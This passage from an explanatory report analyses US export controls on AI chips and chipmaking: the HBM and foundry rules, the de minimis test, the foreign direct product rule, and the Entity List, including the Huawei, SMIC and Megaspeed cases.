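BIS eased this restriction in October 2023 because, according to Mondaq, it did not want to unduly undermine Americans' ability to work for companies headquartered in the United States or closely allied countries. An American engineer employed by ASML can now service a machine in Wuhan if the Dutch government allows ASML to do the work. The same work can require an American licence if the Chinese factory employs the engineer directly.

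### High-bandwidth memory

Since December 2024, paragraph c of entry 3A090 has covered memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The calculation divides the memory's bandwidth by the area of its package or stack. A typical stack of HBM3, the generation in Nvidia's H100, supplies up to 819 GB/s from a footprint of about 121 mm². Each of the graphics-memory chips on an RTX 4090 supplies 84 GB/s from a package of about 168 mm²:

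HBM3: 819 ÷ 121 ≈ 6.8

Graphics memory: 84 ÷ 168 = 0.5

The gap is wide, so the limit covers HBM with little risk of including the memory in consumer products. It also covers memory that does not follow the industry's HBM standard, which prevents manufacturers from avoiding the control by making small design changes.

The exclusion for memory packaged with a processor, as in the H20, applies only if the package's main function is processing, in which case BIS applies the processor tests to the whole package. To prevent sellers from using the exclusion by attaching HBM to a token piece of logic, the entry specifically includes HBM fixed to a chip that serves only as a control interface. A seller could still mount HBM beside a cheap working processor for a customer who wants only the memory. BIS would then have to argue about the package's main function, a much less precise test than a bandwidth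 calculation.

This control stops China from importing HBM, while the via test in the DRAM definition restricts supplies to Chinese factories that make HBM. BIS also controls exports to anywhere in China of tools that etch the holes for the vias, if the tools can cut faster than 7 micrometres a minute, make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, and keep the depth even across the wafer to within 2 per cent.

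### Design software

Suppliers of design software need a licence if they know a customer will use it to design an advanced-node chip for production in China. The rule covers software that lays out circuits and software that simulates how a factory will build the transistors. Whether it applies depends on where the chip will be made. It applies when a Beijing company designs a 7 nm processor for SMIC to manufacture, but not when the same design is for TSMC in Taiwan.

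The same program can lay out a simple 28 nm controller or a 7 nm processor, so the supplier has to find out what the customer is working on and which foundry it will use. A separate control, in force since August 2022, depends on the software itself. It covers software specially designed for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the type TSMC uses at 2 nm, wherever the customer plans to make the chips.

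Designers usually rent their software and need a digital key to keep using it. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security specified that it classifies a key, including one that renews an existing licence, in the same way as the software it unlocks. A supplier can therefore no longer argue that a renewal transfers nothing new to a customer who already has the program.

The government can also impose controls without changing the published rules. In May 2025 BIS wrote to the main design-software companies requiring licences for sales to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade agreement with China.

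### The dies that reached Huawei

Foundries have traditionally relied on customers to tell them what the chips are for. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American controls. The die reportedly matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

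Under guidance to foundries, a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM had been a red flag since October 2023, whatever the customer claimed about its performance. But a bare die that a foundry ships for packaging elsewhere has no HBM yet, and it may also have fewer than 50 billion transistors. TSMC's 7 nm process fits roughly 90 million transistors per square millimetre, so a die would have to be larger than about 550 mm² to reach that number.

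In January 2025, BIS explained, without naming Sophgo, why foundries struggled to check such orders. A chip's performance is hard to work out from its design file, and some contracts prevent the foundry from examining the file. However, the foundry knows which process it is using and can estimate the transistor count or get it from the packager. BIS based its new rule on these facts.

Under the rule, a foundry or packager must presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or finer, or with non-planar transistors, is a data-centre chip under the strictest part of 3A090. It can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

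- An "approved" or "authorised" designer certifies that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and certifies that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company certifies the same thing.

Packages without HBM have higher limits of 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The January text gives no separate figure for 2028, which looks like a drafting error.

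The foundry estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. This tends to overstate the count, since few designs use all the available space, so a chip whose estimate is below the limit can be treated as under it. In a close case, the foundry can use standard software to estimate the count from the design file. The count includes all the advanced dies in a package, so a designer cannot get under the limit by splitting a processor across several of them.

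BIS published an initial list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple, Boeing and Tesla, and 24 approved packagers. Companies headquartered in China cannot join either list. Authorised designers have not yet been vetted for approval, but they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, and have no ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. They must give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which it reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry also completes a questionnaire about each designer. Warning signs include a customer with no website, a price well above the market rate, and senior engineers who also work for a company on the Entity List.

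Sophgo could not have vouched for its own chip under these rules. If TSMC had shipped a bare die to a packager that BIS had not approved, the other two routes would also have been unavailable, and TSMC would have needed a licence. The rules would work less well against a front company in Japan with a hidden Chinese owner, because a foundry knows far more about its manufacturing process than about who controls its customers.

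### The November 2026 tightening and a Chinese phone chip

The January 2025 foundry rule left a route for Chinese designers with smaller chips and also had a legal weakness. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that Commerce had not been enforcing it and that "arcane regulatory reasons" had kept it from taking effect. He was probably referring to the foundry rule's dependence on the AI Diffusion Rule, which introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Without that requirement, a foundry could presume that a chip was controlled and still not need a licence to send it to many countries.

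The November 2026 rule adds a worldwide licence requirement to the end-use controls. According to National Law Review, foundries and packagers now need a licence for any chip in the strictest part of 3A090, wherever it is going, if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. BIS also removed the two transistor-count methods of overcoming the presumption for designers in China, other countries of concern and the five countries it added to the licensing list in November, and for designers elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in any of these places.

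A phone processor shows the effect. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, designed the XRING O1, which TSMC makes at 3 nm. The chip has about 19 billion transistors on a die of 109 mm². Xiaomi advertises its AI unit at 44 trillion operations per second, which at 8 bits gives:

TPP = 44 × 8 = 352

The phone's graphics processor adds to this, but the total is far below the 4,800 threshold, and Xiaomi does not sell the chip for data centres. The chip's performance therefore puts it outside 3A090. Before November, TSMC could rebut the presumption by packaging the chip in Taiwan and certifying that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. TSMC no longer has that option, and Xiaomi cannot become an approved or authorised designer because it is Chinese. McGuire said that the company would now have to apply for a licence to make a 3 nm phone chip at TSMC.

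The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers. TSMC must treat the processor as a controlled AI chip when shipping it to Xiaomi, but a shop that sells the finished phone abroad does not have to. The presumption is clearly too broad in this case. McGuire defended it as a way to cut off every route for evasion, saying that China had illicitly made millions of chips at TSMC. He said American companies such as Qualcomm might also gain phone-chip sales in China, but that this was not the purpose.

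Companies outside China are affected too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot be authorised, because Israel is not in the eligible country groups. They face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, says that TSMC paused several shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked their compliance. TSMC has not confirmed this. An unnamed source quoted in the report said the rule affected processors for phones, self-driving cars and other consumer electronics.

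Authorised designers in friendly countries also have a deadline to apply for approval, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved in April from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer is authorised only if it has applied, and only for 180 days from its application. A company that applies on the last day would lose its status on 29 June 2027 if BIS had not approved it by then.

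## How US rules reach goods made abroad

TSMC may need a US licence to ship the phone processor it makes in Taiwan for Xiaomi, a Chinese company. BIS can control foreign-made goods like this in two ways. The de minimis test depends on how much controlled American content a product contains, and the foreign direct product rule depends on how the product was made. Exporters have to check both.

### Measuring American content

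"De minimis" is a legal term for an amount too small to matter. The usual limit for American parts is 25 per cent of a product's value. Under the regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the manufacturer counts only the American parts that would need a licence if shipped separately to the product's destination country. It then divides their market value by the price of the product.

Suppose a Finnish company sells an airport baggage scanner for $1 million. The scanner contains $180,000 of American signal converters that need a licence for China, and $150,000 of American motors and cables that do not. If the buyer is in China, only the converters count:

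$180,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 18 per cent

This is below the limit, so the company does not need American permission. If the buyer is in North Korea, the motors and cables count too, because the United States requires a licence to send almost anything there:

$330,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 33 per cent

The limit for North Korea is 10 per cent, so the scanner is subject to the EAR. The company cannot lower the share by buying the parts from an American subsidiary at a token price, because it has to value them at the market price.

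The test does not count the technology and source code that a manufacturer uses in design or production, so a chip that TSMC makes on American machines from a layout drawn with American software can count as having no American content. An American part that needs a licence only because the buyer is on the Entity List does not count towards the share either.

BIS has removed the threshold for some chipmaking tools. Since December 2024, a foreign-made etching machine worth millions of dollars can fall under the EAR if it contains one American chip of a listed type, perhaps worth a few dollars, and is going to China.

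### Looking at the production process

Under the foreign direct product rule, a "direct product" is something made directly by using software or a technology, such as a blueprint or process recipe. The rule can apply to a foreign-made item if its manufacturer used American technology or software that the rule specifies. It can also apply if the factory used essential equipment, including testing machines, that is itself a direct product of such technology or software. Neither condition depends on the percentage of American content in the item. Hamamoto (2026), in *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, a guide for Japanese exporters, points out that the equipment need not be American-built, so a Japanese machine based on American technology can be enough.

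The rule has several versions, and each sets conditions on the product, its destination or its user, as well as on how the manufacturer made the item. Most versions that matter for chips apply only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the sale meets the condition on destination or user.

Suppose SK Hynix sells a stack of HBM3 memory from South Korea to a chip designer in Shanghai. The stack contains no American parts, so its de minimis share is zero. But SK Hynix makes its memory with equipment from American companies, and that equipment is a direct product of American technology. Entry 3A090 includes HBM3, and the advanced-computing version of the foreign direct product rule covers everything in that entry. SK Hynix also knows the memory is going to China. The stack is therefore subject to the EAR and needs a licence, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

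The United States used the direct product rule to apply its memory controls to SK Hynix and Samsung, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Without the rule, the controls would have restricted only Micron, the American supplier.

### The Huawei rule of 2020

After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American companies needed a licence to sell it even simple parts. But the listing applied only to items subject to the EAR, which did not include Huawei's own processors. TSMC made them in Taiwan from designs by Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, and they contained too little controlled American content to exceed the de minimis limit.

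An existing direct product rule covered goods only if they were made from certain sensitive American technology and were themselves under national security controls. Ordinary phone processors were not under those controls, so TSMC kept making them for Huawei. Huawei could also buy many other foreign-made parts. An American company needed a licence to sell Huawei an uncontrolled connector, but a Taiwanese company did not need one to sell Huawei a circuit board containing the same connector.

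BIS closed this gap in two steps. In May 2020 it extended the rule to chips that Huawei had designed and a foreign factory had made with American equipment. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, such as standard phone processors. In August 2020 BIS dropped the requirement that Huawei be the designer. The rule now covers any foreign-made item that meets the production test if Huawei is a party to the sale, or if the item will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders. A South Korean company therefore needs a licence to sell memory to a German contractor if it knows the contractor is using the memory in equipment for Huawei. BIS guidance confirms that the rule applies to companies outside the United States.

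The rule's breadth became clear in April 2023, when Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives, agreed to pay BIS $300 million. According to Hamamoto, the company and its Singapore subsidiary had sold Huawei about 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion, between August 2020 and September 2021. Most Chinese companies could buy such drives without a licence. Seagate needed one because it had made the drives abroad with equipment based on American technology and the buyer was Huawei. Its two main competitors had already stopped selling to Huawei.

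### The versions that matter for AI chips

BIS marks Huawei's entry on the Entity List with "footnote 1", and it has since created similar footnotes for other groups. A company on the list without a footnote needs a licence for goods that are subject to the EAR for some other reason, but these special versions do not apply to it. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out the versions in force at the end of 2024. Six matter most for AI chips:

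| Version | Foreign-made product | Destination or user | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote 1 (2020) | Any item | Huawei and listed affiliates | Licence, even for goods not on the Commerce Control List |
| Footnote 4 (2022) | Any item | Listed Chinese AI and supercomputing organisations | Same as footnote 1 |
| Advanced computing (2022) | AI chips, computers containing them, and HBM | About 45 countries, and companies anywhere with headquarters in China or another embargoed country | Licence, usually with a presumption of denial for China |
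| Supercomputer (2022) | Any item | Supercomputers in China or Macau | Licence, even for goods not on the Commerce Control List |
| Equipment (2024) | The most capable chipmaking tools | China, Macau and embargoed countries | Licence, unless the shipment qualifies for an exemption |
| Footnote 5 (2024) | A wider range of chipmaking tools | 16 listed organisations, and other factories in China making advanced logic or DRAM | Licence, with similar exemptions |

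In each case, "any item" means any item that meets the production test.

The AI Diffusion Rule extended the advanced-computing version to chips going anywhere in the world. BIS does not enforce that rule, but Hamamoto found the wording still in the regulations in October 2026. A Taiwanese-made AI chip bound for Germany can therefore be subject to the EAR even though the German buyer does not need a licence. The worldwide licence requirement that BIS placed on foundries in November 2026 depends on this worldwide jurisdiction.

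The same version can also apply to a Chinese company's design file for an AI chip. If the company used American software to produce the file, the file can be subject to the EAR when the company sends it to a foreign foundry.

The supercomputer version of the rule depends on what the buyer is building. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system with a peak speed of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, in a space of no more than 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. An H100 can do about 67 trillion per second at 32 bits, so roughly 3,000 of them would reach the 32-bit threshold. A Taiwanese supplier could need a licence to sell ordinary power-supply chips for a cluster of that size in China.

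Footnote 4 follows the Huawei model closely. In October 2022, BIS tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations and applied Footnote 4 to them. Other versions of the direct product rule cover spacecraft, military goods, Iran, and Russia and Belarus. Another, which came with the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, covers the weights of advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training).

### The equipment rule and its exemptions

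Under the equipment and footnote 5 versions, a chipmaking tool can also qualify if it contains a chip made with American-derived equipment. A South Korean company might design and build a deposition machine entirely with its own technology, but buy the controller chip from a Taiwanese foundry that uses an American etching machine. That chip is enough for the deposition machine to meet the production test.

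In the preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that American tools are so common in chip factories that exporters should treat any listed machine with a chip inside as a red flag. CSIS concluded that this could conceivably cover the chipmaking equipment of every company in the world, including Chinese companies using Chinese chips, but it did not expect the United States to be able to enforce the rule inside China. The rule mainly affects American and allied companies, which have more to lose by breaking it. American toolmakers had been moving production abroad to keep supplying China, and the rule makes it harder for them to argue that a machine built in Malaysia is outside the EAR.

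The rule exempts companies shipping from 33 countries, unless the company's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or an embargoed country. The exempt countries, listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Countries Excluded From Certain Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment License Requirements* (2024), include Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain. The bureau explained that these governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the authority to control the equipment themselves, though the exemption does not require them to use that authority. Companies shipping from other countries can qualify only if the government there has equivalent controls.

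South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list of exempt countries. Officials told CSIS that the exemption gave South Korea a reason to align its controls with those of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. CSIS added that South Korea might prefer to let American law restrict the exports, since China would then have less reason to retaliate against it.

The exemption depends on where a company ships from. ASML does not need an American licence under the equipment rule to ship a machine from the Netherlands, though it may need a Dutch one. It could need an American licence to ship the same machine from Taiwan. CSIS argued that this gives companies such as ASML less reason to relocate, because American controls will apply to them after they move. That is true of a move to Singapore, but ASML could move to France, which is also on the list of exempt countries,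 and keep the exemption.

BIS had already tried a similar approach with ASML's older immersion machines. In October 2023 it removed the de minimis threshold for machines going to factories that make advanced logic chips, unless the exporting country controlled the machines itself. The Netherlands added them to its control list in September 2024, so the US rule no longer applied to exports from there. US pressure may have contributed to the Dutch decision, but this is not proven. Congress is now considering the MATCH Act, which would give allies a deadline to adopt matching controls.

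### The argument over extraterritorial reach

Many governments object that the United States is regulating what foreign companies do in their own countries. International law generally lets a state regulate people and conduct on its territory, and its own citizens abroad, but neither power covers a Dutch company selling a Dutch-made machine to China.

The dispute is much older than AI chips. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, so their American origin gave Washington no authority over the companies using them. France and Britain told companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the restrictions within months.

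The United States justifies controlling foreign-made goods by the American technology used to make them. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that it already restricted certain tools when they came from the United States, so it should also restrict the same tools made abroad if the foreign company needed American technology to make them or a critical component. This argument is easier to accept for a chip made almost entirely on American machines than for a South Korean tool that contains one such chip.

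The US rules also have a diplomatic drawback, because other countries can claim the same power over goods made abroad. In October 2025 China announced controls on some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, though it suspended the controls the following month.

The practical case for extraterritorial rules is that foreign suppliers would otherwise replace American ones. If the United States stopped only Lam Research from selling etching machines to a Chinese factory, the factory could turn to Tokyo Electron. Lam would lose the sale and China would still get a machine. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, South Korea or Europe. BIS takes the same problem into account in its licensing policy for footnote 5, under which it generally considers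 an application case by case if an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job.

This is a strong argument for including foreign suppliers, but it does not settle who should control them. Raimondo concluded that the United States had to work with its allies, and CSIS noted that the same package expanded American unilateral authority. Agreement between governments would avoid the legal objection, but negotiations take time, and Chinese factories can keep buying in the meantime.

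Foreign companies also have a reason to stop using American technology. A manufacturer can get under the de minimis limit by replacing a few parts, but to escape the direct product rule it may have to replace most of the important machines in its factory, which few chipmakers can do today. Some companies are more cautious than the law requires. Hamamoto reports that Japanese exporters sometimes stop permitted sales because they assume that every version of the direct product rule applies to shipments from Japan.

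## The Entity List: controls on named firms

Both the Huawei rule and footnote 4 work through the Entity List. BIS first published the list in 1997 to tell exporters about organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. BIS has since widened the grounds for listing, and the list now includes chip designers, cloud companies, universities and a few street addresses.

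### How a firm gets on and off the list

To list a foreign organisation, BIS needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted, or poses a significant risk of acting, against the national security or foreign policy interests of the United States. This test is much easier to meet than the one for a criminal conviction, and the organisation need not have broken any law. eCFR's *Part 744*, the online text of the rules on uses and users, gives examples that include supporting terrorism and obstructing an end-use check, in which officials confirm what a buyer is doing with American goods. A company can be listed because of something outside its control, such as its government repeatedly refusing to let the officials visit. BIS may not list a US person, so it cannot list the American subsidiary of a listed Chinese company.

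BIS can also list an address without naming anyone there, for instance when several listed organisations use it. Any company using that address then faces the same restrictions as a listed organisation. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the last batch before a pause of more than a year, added 26 organisations and three addresses in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

The End-User Review Committee decides whom to list. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members are the departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any member can propose a name. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal, unless the members unanimously postpone it. Adding an organisation takes a majority of three votes, while removing one or changing its entry requires unanimity. An agency that disagrees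 with the result can appeal to two higher committees and then to the President.

An organisation that wants to get off the list writes to the chair with its reasons. BIS can remove an organisation that has stopped the activities that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume them, or that no longer poses a significant risk. A single agency can block the removal unless a higher body overrules it. For example, BIS listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products to monitor and censor the web, and removed it that October after the company agreed to leave dozens of countries.

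### What a listing forbids

Each entry states which goods need a licence and how BIS will review applications. Most entries cover everything subject to the EAR and carry a presumption of denial, but the committee can choose narrower terms. The requirement applies whenever the listed organisation is the buyer, a middleman, the recipient or the end user. The only licence exception BIS allows is a narrow one for aviation safety in India and Pakistan. For example, an exporter can ship some weaker data-centre chips to an unlisted Chinese buyer after notifying BIS, but needs a licence to send the same chips to a listed one.

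Many dealings with a listed firm remain legal. A Swiss company can sell it a machine that falls outside the EAR, and an American company can buy its products, provided the American company isn't dealing in illegally exported goods. Anyone can send the firm published research. The listing does not freeze the firm's money.

### Why courts rarely overturn a listing

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks enough evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempted BIS's export control decisions from that kind of review and from the duty to publish a proposal and invite comments. BIS's rules allow no appeal once the committee has decided on a removal request.

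A listed company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or went beyond the powers Congress gave it. Foreign companies with little presence in the United States have few constitutional rights, and courts accept the argument about powers only when the agency's error is obvious. In 2020 BIS listed Changji Esquel, a cotton spinner in Xinjiang, over allegations of forced labour. The company denied the allegations and sued, arguing that Congress had not authorised listings on human rights grounds. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that this claim was unlikely to succeed, without deciding whether the company had used forced labour. *Out of Control*, a law journal article on the foreign direct product rule, is similarly pessimistic about legal challenges to that rule.

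Companies have had more success challenging the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which has no such exemption. Xiaomi won an injunction in 2021 against its designation under an earlier version of that list. Alibaba challenged its inclusion in June 2026, and in late October a federal judge ruled in its favour and blocked certain Pentagon restrictions, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but it cites Reuters for the ruling.

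### Four other lists

News reports call several government lists "the blacklist", although their legal effects differ widely. Suppose an American company wants to sell a box of ordinary gloves to a Chinese firm:

| List the firm is on | Who decides | Can the company sell it the gloves? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | End-User Review Committee | Usually only with a licence |
| Unverified List | BIS | Yes, once the buyer signs a statement about the use and accepts checks |
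| Military End-User List | End-User Review Committee | Yes, because gloves are not among the restricted items |
| Chinese military companies | Defense Department | Yes |
| Specially Designated Nationals | Treasury | No, unless the Treasury authorises it |

The Unverified List names firms whose reliability BIS has not been able to confirm. Those that don't cooperate can move to the Entity List, as several did in October 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

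The Military End-User List covers companies that the government has determined are part of certain foreign armed forces or support them. For China, it restricts a specified set of goods, including many electronics. The list is not complete, so an exporter who knows that an unlisted Chinese buyer is a military end user also needs a licence to sell it those goods.

The Defense Department must publish its list of Chinese military companies every year until the end of 2030, according to its June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026). The list's main legal effect is to bar the department from contracting with the companies on it, and exporters face no new licence requirement. The Treasury's sanctions are the most severe of the five. They freeze any assets the target has within American jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to have any dealings with it, including as a customer.

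### How much depends on the wording

BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates in May 2019, after the Justice Department had charged the company with evading sanctions on Iran. The entry covered everything subject to the EAR, and licence applications faced a presumption of denial. Within days BIS issued a temporary general licence so that suppliers could keep maintaining existing networks and phones, and it extended that licence until August 2020. When BIS later extended the restrictions to foreign-made goods, it kept case-by-case review for those that support telecoms equipment below the 5G level.

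SMIC, the Chinese foundry, received more lenient terms in December 2020. Its suppliers also needed a licence for everything subject to the EAR, but BIS presumed denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or finer and reviewed the rest case by case. The word "uniquely" narrowed the presumption considerably, because factories use most chipmaking machines for several generations of chips. An etching machine that works for both 14 nm and 7 nm production is not uniquely required for either. By 2022 SMIC was making 7 nm chips with the kind of deep ultraviolet machines that factories also use for older processes.

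BIS approved most applications to supply Huawei and SMIC over about five months from November 2020, according to documents released by a House committee and reported by Reuters in October 2021. Huawei was on the Entity List for the whole of that period, and SMIC from December. BIS granted 69 per cent of applications to supply Huawei, approving 113 licences worth $61 billion, and more than nine in ten applications to supply SMIC, approving 188 worth nearly $42 billion. These sums are the maximum that suppliers could ship, and actual sales may have been much lower.

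Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to supply them. TSMC had stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020, but the Taiwanese listing applies whether or not the US has jurisdiction over goods made in Taiwan.

BIS already had footnote 4 when it turned to AI chip designers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities* describes the December 2022 batch, which included several AI chip developers with close government ties. One was Cambricon, whose entry has the footnote, so a foreign foundry using American equipment needs a licence to make any chip for it, however weak. Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's largest maker of NAND memory, was listed in the same batch without the footnote, so a Japanese toolmaker could still sell it a machine that was not otherwise subject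 to the EAR. In October 2023, alongside the package covered in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), BIS applied footnote 4 to 13 more organisations, the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries.

Later batches were larger and more varied. The December 2024 batch added 140 organisations and changed 14 existing entries, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Most of the additions were toolmakers, chip factories or companies that bought equipment for them, but BIS also included investment firms that it accused of helping China acquire foreign chip companies. In January 2025 it listed Zhipu, a developer of AI models, and its affiliates. In March it added 80 organisations from several countries, including six subsidiaries of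 the server maker Inspur and a non-profit AI institute in Beijing. The Federal Register (2025) records 32 more additions that September, 23 of them in China.

### Megaspeed

On 23 November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, and six other firms. Megaspeed began as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming company and became a major customer of Nvidia. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it sent Nvidia's chips to China. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Supplying the firms with anything subject to the EAR requires a licence, with a presumption of denial. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive.

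Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. It said in November that it had hired a US law firm to check its compliance. A week before the listing, MSFusion, one of the other six, denied any ownership link with Megaspeed. BIS placed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry says the company is not Malaysian, according to International Business Times UK's *Alibaba's AI Boom Meets NVIDIA Scandal* (2026). The ministry is probably right, because the prefix "PT" usually marks an Indonesian limited company.

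The government was slow to list Megaspeed. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz) gives a chronology from a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce departments. Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal list of customers it would not sell to. Around the same time, BIS agents carried out an end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang, then a senior Megaspeed executive. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List for another 17 months.

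In November 2026, the press reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. China calls that accusation groundless. Jensen Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on the day of the listing. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, blamed Commerce for the delay, saying that "many other departments were pushing for this, and Commerce had the pen". Trump defended Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as careful not to upset China. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide on Megaspeed and imposed restrictions in the meantime. After the listing, he said Commerce still had to explain the delay to Congress (The Business Times, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*).

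The delay is hard to justify by the legal standard alone, because BIS can list a firm without proving smuggling. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 suggests concern was already serious. Investigators sometimes prefer not to alert a suspect, but by then they had interviewed a senior Megaspeed executive.

One of the seven firms, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing capacity in South-East Asia, and had taken some of their assets as collateral. Corporate records show that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged equipment and intellectual property to Apex in June 2024. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" because Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions",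 and promised to pursue all legal avenues.

Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* notes that Washington had for years allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in this way, and that it is unclear which findings led to Apex's listing. The pledge is a plausible reason for concern because it could have given Alibaba a claim on restricted servers if Speedmatrix had defaulted. BIS has published no evidence that Apex ever took possession of any restricted servers. Even a convincing denial may not help Alibaba in court, because the standard covers future risk and the judge cannot review the decision in the way allowed in the Pentagon case. A request to the committee is probably a better option, but granting it requires a unanimous vote.

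### Which chips Megaspeed can still buy

BIS left footnote 4 out of all seven entries. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who had defended BIS's foundry rule, argued that the listing would therefore have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia processors, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. In Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, he suggests that the omission was either an oversight or a deliberate attempt to limit the restrictions. BIS replied that it was now illegal to export any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed, wherever the chip was made.

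The text of the rules supports BIS on the most powerful chips. Without footnote 4, the listing applies only to goods that are subject to the EAR for another reason. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* make any chip in entry 3A090 subject to the EAR if it is made with the specified American technology or equipment. The advanced-computing version has applied worldwide since the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes. National Law Review reports that BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 but kept this worldwide reach.

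Nvidia's B300 is far above the thresholds in 3A090. If a seller ships one from Taiwan to Megaspeed in Singapore, the chip is subject to the EAR and needs a licence, which BIS will presumably refuse. So McGuire's claim is wrong for this chip. He could more reasonably say that the listing adds little, because the seller already needed a licence for Singapore after 19 November. But the listing changes the review from case by case to a presumption of denial. It also closes a possible gap when the end user is an American company. Such a company's purchases in Singapore are exempt from the country requirement, but they need a licence if Megaspeed is the middleman.

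McGuire is right about weaker chips. The H20 is outside 3A090, so the advanced-computing rule does not apply to it. If TSMC makes an H20 and the seller ships it straight from Taiwan to Singapore, it is normally outside the EAR, so Megaspeed can buy it without a licence. The de minimis test doesn't change this, because it ignores parts controlled only because the buyer is listed. Megaspeed can buy Nvidia's RTX 4090 D gaming card without a licence for the same reason. It can also buy many foreign-made networking chips and ordinary server processors without one. Footnote 4 would have covered nearly all of these goods.

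Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the route as well as the chip. If the seller sent the same H20 from a warehouse in California, the chip would be subject to the EAR and the sale would need a licence.

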